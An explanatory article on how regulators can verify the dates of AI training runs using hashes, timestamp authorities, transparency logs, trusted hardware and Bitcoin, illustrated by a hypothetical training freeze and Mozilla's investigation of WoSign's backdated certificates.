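# Proving when an AI training event occurred: hardware clocks, trusted execution environments and blockchain timestamps

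## What a timestamp proves about an AI training run

A timestamp ties a piece of data to a date and time. Timestamps are useful in regulating artificial intelligence because rules on AI increasingly contain dates and deadlines. A company may have to report a serious incident within a fixed number of hours or days. A law may treat a model differently if it existed before a cut-off date. Two governments may agree that neither will train a large model until a certain date. Such rules work only if an outsider can check when something happened, but most of the evidence is on computers that belong to the party being checked.

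In a hypothetical case, a developer promises a regulator a 90-day freeze, from 1 March to 29 May, during which it will not train any large model. In June it reports that it kept the promise and that its last large training run, run R, ended on 28 February. A training run is the computation, often weeks long and spread over thousands of chips, that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The regulator does not trust the developer. The developer's servers hold many dated files and logs, but an engineer with the right permissions can set a server's clock to any date and save the files again.

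The problem is older than AI. A scientist who wants to prove the date of an idea can record it in a notebook with sewn, numbered pages, where adding or removing a page leaves marks. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) pointed out that digital files lack this protection, since an owner can change a file without leaving a trace on the disk. They wanted a method that dates the data itself, regardless of the disk it is stored on, and that works even if the owner is dishonest.

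In the literature on AI verification, the developer in such a case is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes policing large training runs through the chips that perform them, and assumes a prover that would break the rule if it could still appear to comply. That assumption is right for run R too. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that some agreements between states make each state both prover and verifier, since it has to demonstrate its own compliance while checking everyone else's.

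### From a checkpoint to a commitment

During a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment in training. The last checkpoint of run R is the natural one to date. The developer could deposit a copy with the regulator on 28 February, a solution Haber and Stornetta considered as a "digital safety-deposit box". But the file is enormous, the regulator might lose or corrupt its copy, and the developer would be giving away its most valuable secret.

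A hash avoids most of this. A hash function h takes a file x of any length and computes a short fingerprint, h(x). The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. The fingerprint is easy to compute, but finding two different files with the same one is infeasible in practice, even though such pairs must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints. So the developer can send the regulator h(x) on 28 February and keep x private. This is called a commitment. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later substitute a different file without being detected. If a dispute arises, the developer must produce x for the commitment to prove anything. The regulator then computes the hash again, and a match shows that the file is the same to the last bit.

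A short record needs random bytes added before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. Someone who suspects that the developer has committed to a sentence such as "run R ended on 28 February" can hash that sentence with every possible date until one matches. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, commits to lists of predictions years before anyone can judge them, and adds 16 random bytes to each line of the latest lists before hashing it, which makes guessing infeasible.

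The hash also has to be held outside the developer's control. *Modelstamp* (2026), which deals with checking model files before anyone loads them, warns that a matching hash shows only that the file agrees with the record. An attacker can replace both the file and an unsigned record with a matching pair.

A digital signature adds a name. The developer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. What the signature lacks is a reliable date. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the reader can trust the time. (NIST (2025) proposed in April to withdraw the guide because outside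 standards now cover timestamping more fully, and NIST withdrew it in July. The warning still stands.)

Signed records in newer proposals can also contain false dates. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that are bound to the hash of a finished model and can list its data, code and settings, along with the start and end times of the run. Such a statement establishes what the developer claimed and about which file, but its signature will still check out if the developer entered a false end date.

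An attestation is a statement signed by a piece of hardware about the software it is running and that software's state. The private key is stored inside the chip, where the developer should be unable to reach it. In Shavit's design, approved low-level software on each chip copies the weights in its memory at random moments and hashes them, and the chip can then sign the hash with its key. This gives the verifier commitments to the weights at times the developer did not choose. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, and therefore adds physical inspections of a random sample of chips, reasoning that most such attacks leave visible damage.

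### What a dated hash leaves open

Suppose that on 28 February the developer sent the hash of run R's last checkpoint to an outside service that both sides trust, and the service recorded the hash and the time. The checkpoint must have existed by then. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a document must exist before its hash, because nobody can make up a document to fit a hash that already exists. So 28 February is the checkpoint's existed-by date, the latest date by which it must have existed, though it could have been made earlier.

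A timestamp does not show when the developer made the file. Haber and Stornetta note that if any amount of time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document. An older checkpoint submitted at the same moment would have received the same timestamp.

The timestamp also doesn't show how the file was produced. The bytes could come from seven weeks of training, a lightly altered copy of somebody else's model, or a random number generator. The timestamping service received only a 64-character hash. Gracia likewise concedes that sealing the predictions dates them but doesn't make them right. To link a file to a training process, the verifier needs a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and checkpoints from which someone can re-run part of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist commits to checkpoints during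 training, and a verifier then re-runs segments chosen using randomness generated after the commitment. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build a signed record of the training steps for a similar purpose.

A timestamp does not prove who trained the model, because anyone who has the file, or only its hash, can have it stamped. A signature identifies the sender as someone who holds the key, but it does not show that the sender trained the model.

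A timestamp doesn't show what else the developer timestamped. Hashes take almost no effort to make, so a developer could commit to three different accounts of a training run in February and reveal only the convenient one in June. Honest users of timestamps disclose their other commitments. Gracia, for example, leaves withdrawn versions of a list on the record and declares each withdrawal in a later timestamped file. A suspicious verifier should also specify in advance where commitments must be recorded and ask to see all of them. Haber and Stornetta advise businesses to hash every document into a daily log and timestamp the log each evening. The same practice here would also reveal missing documents.

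Setting the earliest possible date takes a different technique. According to Bayer and colleagues, to show that a document existed before some moment, its author must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe, such as sending off its hash. Showing that the document came after some moment requires including something in it that nobody could have predicted earlier. This is usually a challenge value, an unpredictable number that did not exist before a known time. It sets a not-before date, the earliest date at which someone could have made the record.

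A fresh random number gives a not-before date only to things that depend on it. Barker describes a case where a verifier sends such a number and the signer signs it together with a message. The signature must be later than the number, but the message may be years older. Similarly, a developer that pastes a challenge value into its final report on run R gets a not-before date for the report. For the run itself to get one, the value has to affect the training, for instance by fixing the order in which the model sees its data.

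Panossian (2026) used both kinds of date in an experiment on language models, *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*. Panossian hashed the study's sealed plan and obtained a signed timestamp at 17:33:22 UTC on 7 August 2026. The plan named one future output of a public beacon on which NIST publishes a signed random number every minute. That number appeared at 19:28:00 and, combined with the hash of the plan, decided which parts of the experiment received which format of text. The plan's existed-by date is almost two hours before the assignment's not-before date, so a reader can confirm without trusting Panossian that nobody fitted the plan to the draw.

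Panossian also discloses three earlier sealing attempts that failed for technical reasons. One failed after the models had answered all 320 requests, but before anyone had computed a result from the answers. Panossian admits that lessons from a failed attempt can still shape the next design, and a timestamp can't rule that out.

### Five kinds of dated claim

Dated claims about AI training fall into five kinds, which differ in the evidence they need.

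| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A record existed by a date | The last checkpoint of run R existed by 28 February | Its hash, in an outsider's hands by that date, and the file to match |
| A run did not start before a date | Run R started no earlier than 10 January | A challenge value published that day, on which the run depends from its first steps |
| An activity lasted a given time | Run R took about seven weeks | An existed-by date and a not-before date for both the start and the end |
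| One event preceded another | The developer tested the model before releasing it | An existed-by date for the test that falls before the not-before date of the release |
| Nothing happened in an interval | The developer trained nothing large from 1 March to 29 May | An account of what all the relevant chips did throughout |

Bounds on when a run started and ended also bound its duration. Suppose run R depends from the start on a value published on 10 January, and its first checkpoint existed by 12 January. Its last checkpoint depends on a value published on 26 February and existed by 28 February. The run then lasted at least 45 days (12 January to 26 February) and at most 49 (10 January to 28 February). These figures measure elapsed time, and the chips may have stood idle for half of it or worked on something else.

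The developer's statement that "Run R ended on 28 February" combines two claims, that the run had reached a certain checkpoint by that date and that training did not continue afterwards. A timestamp on the checkpoint shows only the first. Engineers could have resumed training from the same checkpoint on 2 March, and the timestamp would still be valid.

Timestamping a file's hash cannot prove that an event did not happen. Harack and colleagues list the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. Panossian encountered this problem on a small scale. The timestamps make the declared experiment hard to tamper with, but they cannot rule out that a dishonest experimenter sent undisclosed requests to the models.

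Shavit proposes to show that a forbidden run did not take place partly by showing which runs did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets a verifier check it. The data centre must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This argument depends on a complete list of the developer's chips, which a timestamp cannot provide.

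### Backdating and postdating

Backdating gives a record a date earlier than the true one, and postdating (which Haber and Stornetta call forward-dating) gives it a later one. A verifier should worry about whichever would benefit the prover.

A developer facing a freeze wants to backdate its runs, for example by presenting a model it trained in April as run R, finished on 28 February. Requiring an existed-by date prevents this, because nobody outside the developer could have recorded in February the hash of a file that first existed in April. A developer that presents an unstamped checkpoint in June may be telling the truth when it says the run finished in February, but it can no longer get a February timestamp to prove it.

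Timestamping records routinely also helps. Haber and Stornetta observe that if a company stamps all its documents as it creates them, it is too late to alter the incriminating ones by the time anyone learns which they are. For an AI developer, this means stamping every checkpoint and log from the start, before a regulator asks about any particular run.

A developer that claims fresh safety tests has the opposite interest, because it may want January results from an early version of its model to pass for May's. An existed-by date doesn't prevent this, since anyone can stamp an old report today. *Modelstamp* raises the same issue about model files, where an old file and its original record stay valid forever, and neither hashing nor a secret key shows whether a newer version has replaced the file. To check that the tests are recent, the verifier needs a challenge value. For example, it could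 send the developer a random number on 20 May and require the tests to use that number, perhaps to pick the questions.

A developer that secretly trained a model in April, during the freeze, could have reason either to backdate it to before 1 March or to postdate it to after 29 May. A regulator that demands only proof that a model existed by a certain date can prevent backdating but not postdating. To prevent both, it could also publish a challenge value when the freeze ends and accept a later run as new only if the training depends on that value from its first step.

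### How exact a date has to be

Most rules on AI count in hours or days, so a clock that is a few seconds wrong is accurate enough. Even a one-minute error in a 90-day freeze is less than a thousandth of one per cent. Loose wording in the rule can cause a much larger error. 1 March begins in Beijing 16 hours before it begins in San Francisco, so a rule that starts a freeze "on 1 March" needs to specify a time zone.

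Small timing errors matter when two events happen close together. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) hashed a written plan before each step of the study and anchored the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger. For three steps, the ledger entry came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, and Gracia concedes that the study relies on its own logs to show that the plan came first. Panossian set a stricter rule for the requests to the models. The company running the models reported times only in whole seconds, so each response had to carry a time at least one full second later than the stamp on its batch of requests.

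A clock that its owner can set is a much more serious problem than one that keeps time poorly, because the owner can make the error as large as they want. Someone who sets a server's clock back two months can give an April checkpoint a February date, even if the clock is otherwise accurate to the millisecond. The verifier should therefore ask who controls the clock before asking how accurate it is.

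One option is to avoid relying on any single party's clock. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The prover and the verifier receive the hashes at practically the same moment, and each can date them by its own clock.

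## Dating a record with a timestamp authority or public log

To show that run R's last checkpoint existed by a certain date, the developer can send its hash to a timestamp authority, a service that signs the hash together with the time. The usual procedure comes from RFC 3161, an internet standard titled *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001).

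### Timestamping run R's last checkpoint

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer hashes the checkpoint. A large checkpoint usually fills many files, so it hashes each file, lists the hashes and then hashes the list.
2. It sends the authority a request with the final hash, the name of the hash function and preferably a nonce, a large random number that it has not used before. The request contains neither the checkpoint nor the developer's name.
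3. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It puts the hash, the nonce, the time and a serial number into a token, signs the token with a key that it reserves for timestamps, and sends it back.
4. The developer checks the signature and makes sure that the token contains the same hash and nonce. A different nonce would suggest that someone had replayed an old reply. It also checks the authority's certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to this authority, in case the issuer has revoked it.
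5. In June the developer gives the regulator the checkpoint and the token. The regulator hashes the checkpoint again, compares the result with the hash in the token, checks the signature and the certificate, and reads the time.

The authority takes no part in the last step. Haber and Stornetta noted in 1991 that a service that signs its timestamps does not need to keep records, because the client holds the proof.

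The token gives the time when the authority created it, to the second or finer. This time is always in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a developer in San Francisco that requests a token at 20:00 on 28 February gets one dated 1 March.

The accuracy field gives the possible error in either direction. If the time is 23:59:59 on 28 February and the accuracy is one second, the authority created the token between 23:59:58 and midnight. The regulator should use the later limit as the existed-by date. The field is optional, and an authority may state its accuracy in its published policy instead. The baseline policy in *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) specifies an accuracy of one second or better.

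RFC 3161 requires each token from an authority to have a unique serial number, but the numbers don't have to be consecutive or increasing. A gap therefore doesn't show that a token is missing, and a higher number doesn't show that a token is later. To put two tokens in order, the regulator has to compare their times. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its own tokens, the times must differ by more than the sum of the two accuracies. For example, two tokens that are each accurate to one second must be more than two seconds apart.

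### Signing before or after the timestamp

The regulator may also want the developer to sign a statement, such as "this is the final checkpoint of run R". The developer can sign it before or after getting a timestamp, and the order changes what the timestamp proves. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, February 2026), published as RFC 9921, standardised both orders for records in COSE, a compact format for signed data.

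In the sign-then-timestamp mode, the developer signs the statement and sends the authority a hash of the signature. The authority's token shows that the signature, and therefore the statement it was computed from, existed by the stated time. After the developer's certificate expires, a verifier can still see that the developer signed while it was valid. However, the token sits outside the signed part of the record, so an attacker could remove or replace it.

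In the timestamp-then-sign mode, the developer gets a token for the statement, then signs the statement and the token together. The token proves that the statement existed by the token's date. The developer must have signed after that date, because the signature covers the token, but the token doesn't establish how long after. The standard includes this mode because public logs often store only the signed part of a record, and would lose a token attached outside it.

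Birkholz and colleagues warn verifiers not to treat the time in such a token as the time of signing. Suppose the developer gets a token for its statement on 28 February, and a thief steals the developer's signing key in March. The developer has the key revoked, but in April the thief signs the old statement and token. A verifier that confuses the two modes would conclude that the signature dates from February, before the theft, and accept it. A dishonest developer could use the same confusion to fake a safety approval by having the blank form timestamped in February, getting the responsible manager to sign it in June, and presenting the result as a February approval. Only a timestamp on the signature itself can show that someone had signed by a certain date.

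### Stopping the authority from backdating

The regulator also has to trust the authority, because neither the hash nor the signature prevents it from issuing a false timestamp, as Haber and Stornetta point out. To help the developer, an authority could sign a token in June with a February time, and the token would pass all the regulator's checks. A thief with the authority's key could do the same. Adams and colleagues therefore advise distrusting every token signed with a stolen key, including genuine ones, although a complete record of the authority's tokens may help to identify the forgeries. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, which would cost very little for run R and would force a forger to compromise both.

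Haber and Stornetta's own solution was to link each timestamp to the ones before it. When the *n*th client submits a hash yₙ, the service signs a certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time, IDₙ identifies the client, and Lₙ is linking information taken from the previous certificate:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Lₙ includes H(Lₙ₋₁), where H is a hash function. Lₙ₋₁ in turn includes H(Lₙ₋₂), and so on, so each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. After the next request, the service also gives the client the identity of the next requester.

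Suppose run R's checkpoint is request number 500. A regulator that suspects collusion can ask client 501 for its certificate, which must contain run R's hash, then ask client 502, and so on for as long as it likes. If the service tried in June to create a false certificate 500, its hash would not match the one in certificate 501, which another client has held since February. The service can't postdate a certificate either, because it would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. The service could cheat only by inventing a chain of fake clients long enough that the regulator gives up.

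Linking shows only that a document was timestamped between the requests before and after it, so it works best for a busy service, and some clients must keep their certificates. Publishing the chain's latest hash makes cheating even harder, because the service can't change the copies that libraries and readers already have. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints hashes from it in the *New York Times*.

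Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. A pseudorandom generator seeded with the document's hash picks *k* members of a large group, who must each sign the hash with the current time. If a fraction ε of the members would lie, a forger needs about (1/ε)ᵏ attempts to find a hash that selects only liars. With half the members dishonest and 60 signers, that is about 10¹⁸ attempts. Each attempt needs a slightly different document. This would be easy to arrange for a checkpoint, because changing the last digit of a single weight barely affects a model, though Haber and Stornetta count it as a further obstacle for forgers of documents in general.

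A transparency log is a public, append-only list. Its operator regularly signs a short summary of the whole list, computed from the entries' hashes using a Merkle tree. Anyone who has kept an old summary can check that the list still contains everything it did then. If the operator later added an entry among those from February, the list would no longer match February's summaries. The operator might still show different lists to different people, so some logs use independent witnesses to check and countersign the summaries.

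An append-only log protects the order of its entries, but its dates may be less secure. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor. Sigstore warns that the first version of Rekor takes the time from its internal clock and stores it outside the append-only structure, where someone could change it undetected. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the second version no longer issues signed timestamps, so users get them from a separate RFC 3161 authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that will not sign for the new log if no such authority is available.

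Using both a log and an authority makes backdating harder. An authority could still sign a timestamp in June that is dated February, but the record would then appear among the log's June entries. The regulator could also run its own authority, since Sigstore notes that anyone can operate one.

### WoSign's backdated certificates

In 2016, log timestamps helped to expose WoSign, a certificate authority that had been backdating certificates to get around a deadline. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. An industry rule banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing but still common hash function, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date in each certificate, which WoSign filled in itself. WoSign could therefore issue a certificate in January and date it December, and browsers would accept it.

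*WoSign and StartCom*, an investigation by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists 62 SHA-1 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff normally approved certificates of this type by hand during Chinese working hours, and a chart of the times shows a gap for their lunch break. The times on these 62 were spread across all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it much more likely that WoSign had changed the dates than that its staff had worked around the clock that Sunday.

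Six of the certificates provided stronger evidence because they contained timestamps from public logs. Under Google's Certificate Transparency system, a log returns a signed timestamp, which the issuer can embed in a certificate before signing the final version. This is the timestamp-then-sign order, so WoSign must have signed each certificate after the log's timestamp. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* gives the times, here in GMT:

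| Start date that WoSign entered | Timestamp from the log | Full days between |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2015, 20:37 | 4 January 2016, 10:11 | 15 |
| 20 December 2015, 08:29 | 5 January 2016, 05:52 | 15 |
| 20 December 2015, 07:48 | 18 January 2016, 05:33 | 28 |
| 20 December 2015, 03:40 | 31 December 2015, 10:24 | 11 |
| 20 December 2015, 07:49 | 31 December 2015, 10:30 | 11 |
| 20 December 2015, 12:02 | 31 December 2015, 10:20 | 10 |

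The gap was at most 51 hours for all but these six of the 898 certificates of this class that WoSign had issued with embedded log timestamps. But only the first three in the table prove that WoSign broke the ban, since the other log timestamps fall just before the deadline. Mozilla had only circumstantial evidence for the remaining 56 certificates.

The same was true of two certificates from StartCom, another certificate authority, which WoSign had bought without disclosing it. StartCom had issued them to Tyro, an Australian payments company, and dated them the same December day, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. One of them first appeared in a log on 8 June 2016, a day after Tyro's previous certificate expired. The log entry showed only that the certificate existed by then, and a certificate that was really issued in December could also have first been logged in June. Mozilla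 inferred the backdating from the timing and from technical quirks that the certificates shared with WoSign's.

WoSign first blamed the six provable cases on delays and a software bug, and insisted that nearly all the others were genuine. Mozilla's lead investigator, Markham (2016), reported in *WoSign* that the company admitted in October 2016 to backdating 64 certificates, including Tyro's. It had backdated some deliberately, while bugs had triggered the same process for others. WoSign's chief executive, who had approved the Tyro certificates, was to lose the post.

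In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016. It also stopped accepting audits from WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. Firefox would still rely on the date inside the certificate, so WoSign could have evaded this rule by backdating certificates, as it had evaded the previous one. Mozilla therefore threatened to end all trust in both companies, immediately and permanently, if it discovered more backdating. Chrome required more evidence than Firefox did, accepting older certificates only temporarily and only if they met its transparency-log policy or belonged to known customers (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). In *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017), Mozilla scheduled the complete removal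 of both companies from Firefox 58, due in January 2018.

A law that exempts AI models that existed before a cut-off date would repeat the mistake in the SHA-1 ban if regulators took a model's date from the developer's own documentation. The developer could then backdate the model as easily as WoSign backdated a certificate. The law should instead specify which outside timestamp or log entry counts as proof of the date.

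### Logging machine-learning files

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that hashes the files entering and leaving each stage of training, such as datasets and model weights. The code runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields a program from the machine's owner. After each stage, Atlas signs the hashes with a key from the TEE and stores the record in an extended version of Rekor. Each record includes hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data.

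In preliminary tests, Atlas added an overhead of less than 8 per cent to training. The tests fine-tuned, or further trained, relatively small existing models, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave training across many TEEs to future work. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the overhead for a run on thousands of chips. They also assume that the log's operator is honest, so a developer would need to add an independent timestamp authority to use Atlas as proof of a date.

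*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids TEEs by having a neutral platform train the model. Users upload their data and settings but can't run their own code. The platform hashes the inputs and outputs and signs an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of what went into the model.

Creating this record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training took 13 seconds or 231. Both training jobs were tiny and ran on a single computer. Hashing a checkpoint of several terabytes would take much longer, though not long compared with seven weeks of training. The restriction on users' code is a more serious drawback, because the platform supports only a few approved types of training, and a developer of large models would probably not accept that.

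AIBoMGen doesn't yet use a transparency log, and it signs every record with the same key. The platform's operator, or anyone who stole the key, could backdate a record without contradicting any outside evidence.

### Legal weight in the European Union

Under Article 41 of the European Union's eIDAS Regulation (No 910/2014), a court may not reject a timestamp as evidence merely because it is electronic or lacks "qualified" status. If the timestamp is qualified, the court must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since, so anyone who disputes the date has to produce evidence against it. A qualified timestamp from one member state is valid in all the others.

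Only a provider that a national supervisory body has approved can issue qualified timestamps. Article 42 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation requires the provider to use an accurate time source linked to UTC, to bind the time to the data so that any change to the data is detectable, and to sign or seal the result. The European Commission added technical rules in September 2025 with Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929, which refers to two European standards. EN 319 421 sets requirements for running the service, including a clock accurate to within one second. EN 319 422 defines the format of the timestamp and builds on RFC 3161.

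If run R's record had a qualified timestamp, the developer wouldn't have to prove in an EU court that the authority's clock was right. The presumption wouldn't cover whether the file came from run R or whether training stopped on 28 February. Regulators outside the EU can decide how much weight to give the timestamp.

### Multiple commitments and missing files

A developer can mislead a regulator even with genuine timestamps by committing to several accounts of run R and revealing only the convenient one. One account might give the true amount of computation, and another an amount just below the reporting threshold. Similarly, a developer that has to predict whether its next model will pass each of ten tests can timestamp all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of results and later reveal the correct one.

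The regulator would have trouble finding the unused versions. RFC 3161 forbids authorities to name the requester in a token, and a hash doesn't reveal the file's contents. A public log makes all the entries visible, but someone still has to work out which ones belong to the developer. NVIDIA notes that the second version of Rekor has no search index, so the regulator might have to read the whole log.

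Setting rules in advance is easier. The regulator can accept commitments only from one registered account, number them, and require each to include the hash of the one before. At the end of the freeze, it can ask the developer to reveal every file and treat any missing file as a breach. A developer could still timestamp other versions elsewhere, but the regulator would not count them.

Files can also be lost by accident, and a timestamp is useless without its file. Checkpoints are especially at risk because they take up so much space that an engineer might delete an old one or keep only a compressed copy with less precise weights. The copy may behave almost identically, but its hash will be different. Even saving the same weights in a new file format usually changes the hash.

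The developer therefore has to keep the exact original files, along with the token, the authority's certificate and any random bytes added before hashing. If the developer hashed each checkpoint file separately and kept the list of hashes, the regulator could still check the remaining files after one was lost. A rule that relies on timestamps should say how long developers must keep the originals. It should also hold developers responsible for lost files, since otherwise a developer with something to hide could delete a file and claim the loss was accidental.

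### Renewing old timestamps

Even a well-kept timestamp gets weaker with age. Adams and colleagues point out that every signing key has a limited life, and their 2001 standard gives SHA-1 and MD5 as example hash functions, both of which are now unsafe. Haber and Stornetta explain that this is a bigger problem for timestamps than for payments. Past payments remain valid if someone breaks the payment system's cryptography, but breaking a hash function used for timestamps casts doubt on every timestamp that relies on it.

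A developer can keep a timestamp credible by renewing it before anyone breaks the scheme that produced it. Suppose the developer gets a token for run R in February, and three years later has the token timestamped under a newer scheme. Two years after that, someone breaks the old scheme and can forge tokens with any date. The newer timestamp shows that run R's token existed before anyone could forge one, so the February date still stands. Renewing the token after the break would be useless, because by then it could be a forgery.

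The renewal should cover the checkpoint as well as the token. The old token contains only the checkpoint's old hash, so if that hash function is broken, the developer might be able to produce a different file with the same hash. To rule this out, the developer should hash the checkpoint again with a newer function and have the new hash timestamped together with the old token. The developer can do this only if it still has the original files.

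Haber and Stornetta note that a forger needs two meaningful documents with the same hash, which gives text some protection because very few strings of characters make sense in English. Model weights have much less protection, because a developer could change the last digits of millions of weights and still have a working model, leaving a huge number of usable variants to search for a match.

The question of when to renew a timestamp became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Because they named no algorithms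 and withheld their methods, it is unclear whether any hash function or signature used for timestamps is affected, and the statement doesn't justify calling any timestamp scheme broken.

It is still a good reason to renew important timestamps early, because renewal takes little effort and works only before the cryptography is broken. Both companies moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. A developer renewing a token should look for an authority that already uses a post-quantum signature.

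## Dating a record with a blockchain

A developer and a regulator may be unable to agree on a timestamp authority, particularly if they answer to rival governments. They can instead use a blockchain, which is a chain of hashes much like Haber and Stornetta's, except that many independent computers maintain it together and anyone can keep a full copy. The developer records the hash of run R's last checkpoint in the chain, and the regulator later looks for that hash in its own copy.

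The usual choice is Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009. Thousands of computers, called nodes, store its ledger of payments. Some nodes, called miners, compete to add the next block, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. A block is a batch of transactions with an 80-byte header. The header contains the hash of the previous header, a hash that covers all the block's transactions, and a time the miner fills in. A transaction can carry a hash in place of ordinary payment details, which makes timestamping possible.

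### Combining many records in one transaction

Every Bitcoin transaction carries a fee, so early timestamping services put many users' hashes into one transaction. *Decentralized Trusted Timestamping using the Crypto Currency Bitcoin* (Gipp, Meuschke and Gernandt, 2015) describes a service that combined all the hashes it received into a single transaction every 24 hours, for less than $10 a year. OpenTimestamps, a free system that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, combines hashes with a Merkle tree, which transparency logs also use.

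A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs until only one hash is left. Suppose four users submit the hashes a, b, c and d. The server joins a to b and hashes the result, does the same with c and d, and then hashes those two results together:

root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

Only the root goes into the Bitcoin transaction. The user who submitted a keeps b and H(c, d), which are enough to recompute the root from a. This list of neighbouring hashes is the user's path. If anyone changed a, the path would lead to a different root.

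Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the path. With a million records, each path has about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and takes up 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped all 750 million files of the Internet Archive, an online library. A single tree of that size would need a path of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, for each file.

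Bitcoin also arranges a block's transactions in a Merkle tree, so the path then continues to the block header. In Todd's worked example, this second part takes 11 more hashes and some bytes from the transaction. The complete proof for run R would be one or two kilobytes, regardless of the checkpoint's size.

The developer's software sends its hash to public servers, which build a new tree every second and pass the root to a "calendar" server. The calendar's operator promises to get the root into Bitcoin and to publish the rest of the path. The developer gets this promise within about a second, but the proof takes a few hours. Until it downloads the full path, the developer depends on the calendar staying online, so the software uses two calendars by default. Neither can forge a date, because the evidence comes from Bitcoin. Dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps, according to a talk at SFSCON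 (2025), a free-software conference.

### The cost of rewriting the chain

To add a block, a miner has to insert a number in the header that gives it a hash below a set target. The miner can find this number only by trial and error, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Nodes follow whichever valid chain took the most computation to produce.

Suppose that in mid-June the developer wanted to insert a record into a block from 28 February. The new record would change that block's header, and therefore every header after it. The developer would have to redo about 15,000 blocks, at 144 a day for 107 days, and overtake the other miners while they kept adding new ones. Nobody with less than half of the network's computing power could expect to succeed. The chain is therefore very good evidence of the order of its blocks and what they contain.

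The newest blocks are less secure than older ones. Two miners sometimes find a block at nearly the same moment, and the network splits until one branch gets ahead. Nodes then drop the other branch in a chain reorganisation, and its transactions usually go into a later block. Gipp and colleagues treat a timestamp as settled once five more blocks have followed, about an hour later on average.

The order of blocks also may not match the order in which people submitted their records. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, points out that OpenTimestamps may commit an earlier submission after a later one. The delay between submission and commitment matters when events are close together, as they were for Gracia, whose plans sometimes reached the chain minutes after the first results.

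### How wrong a block's time can be

The time in the header is much less reliable than the order of the blocks, because the miner chooses it. Nodes apply two checks, which Bitcoin Core PR Review Club, a group that studies changes to Bitcoin's main software, describes:

- The time must be later than the median of the times in the previous 11 blocks.
- It must be no more than two hours ahead of the current time.

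If blocks arrive every ten minutes, the median timestamp is that of the sixth most recent block and is about an hour old. A miner can therefore date a block anywhere from about an hour in the past to two hours in the future, according to an answer on Bitcoin Stack Exchange. A block can have an earlier timestamp than the block before it.

An error in a block's timestamp can make an existed-by date false only if the timestamp is too early. If a miner dates the block two hours early, the proof could give a time at which run R's checkpoint did not yet exist. A timestamp two hours late makes the existed-by date later than necessary, but the date is still true.

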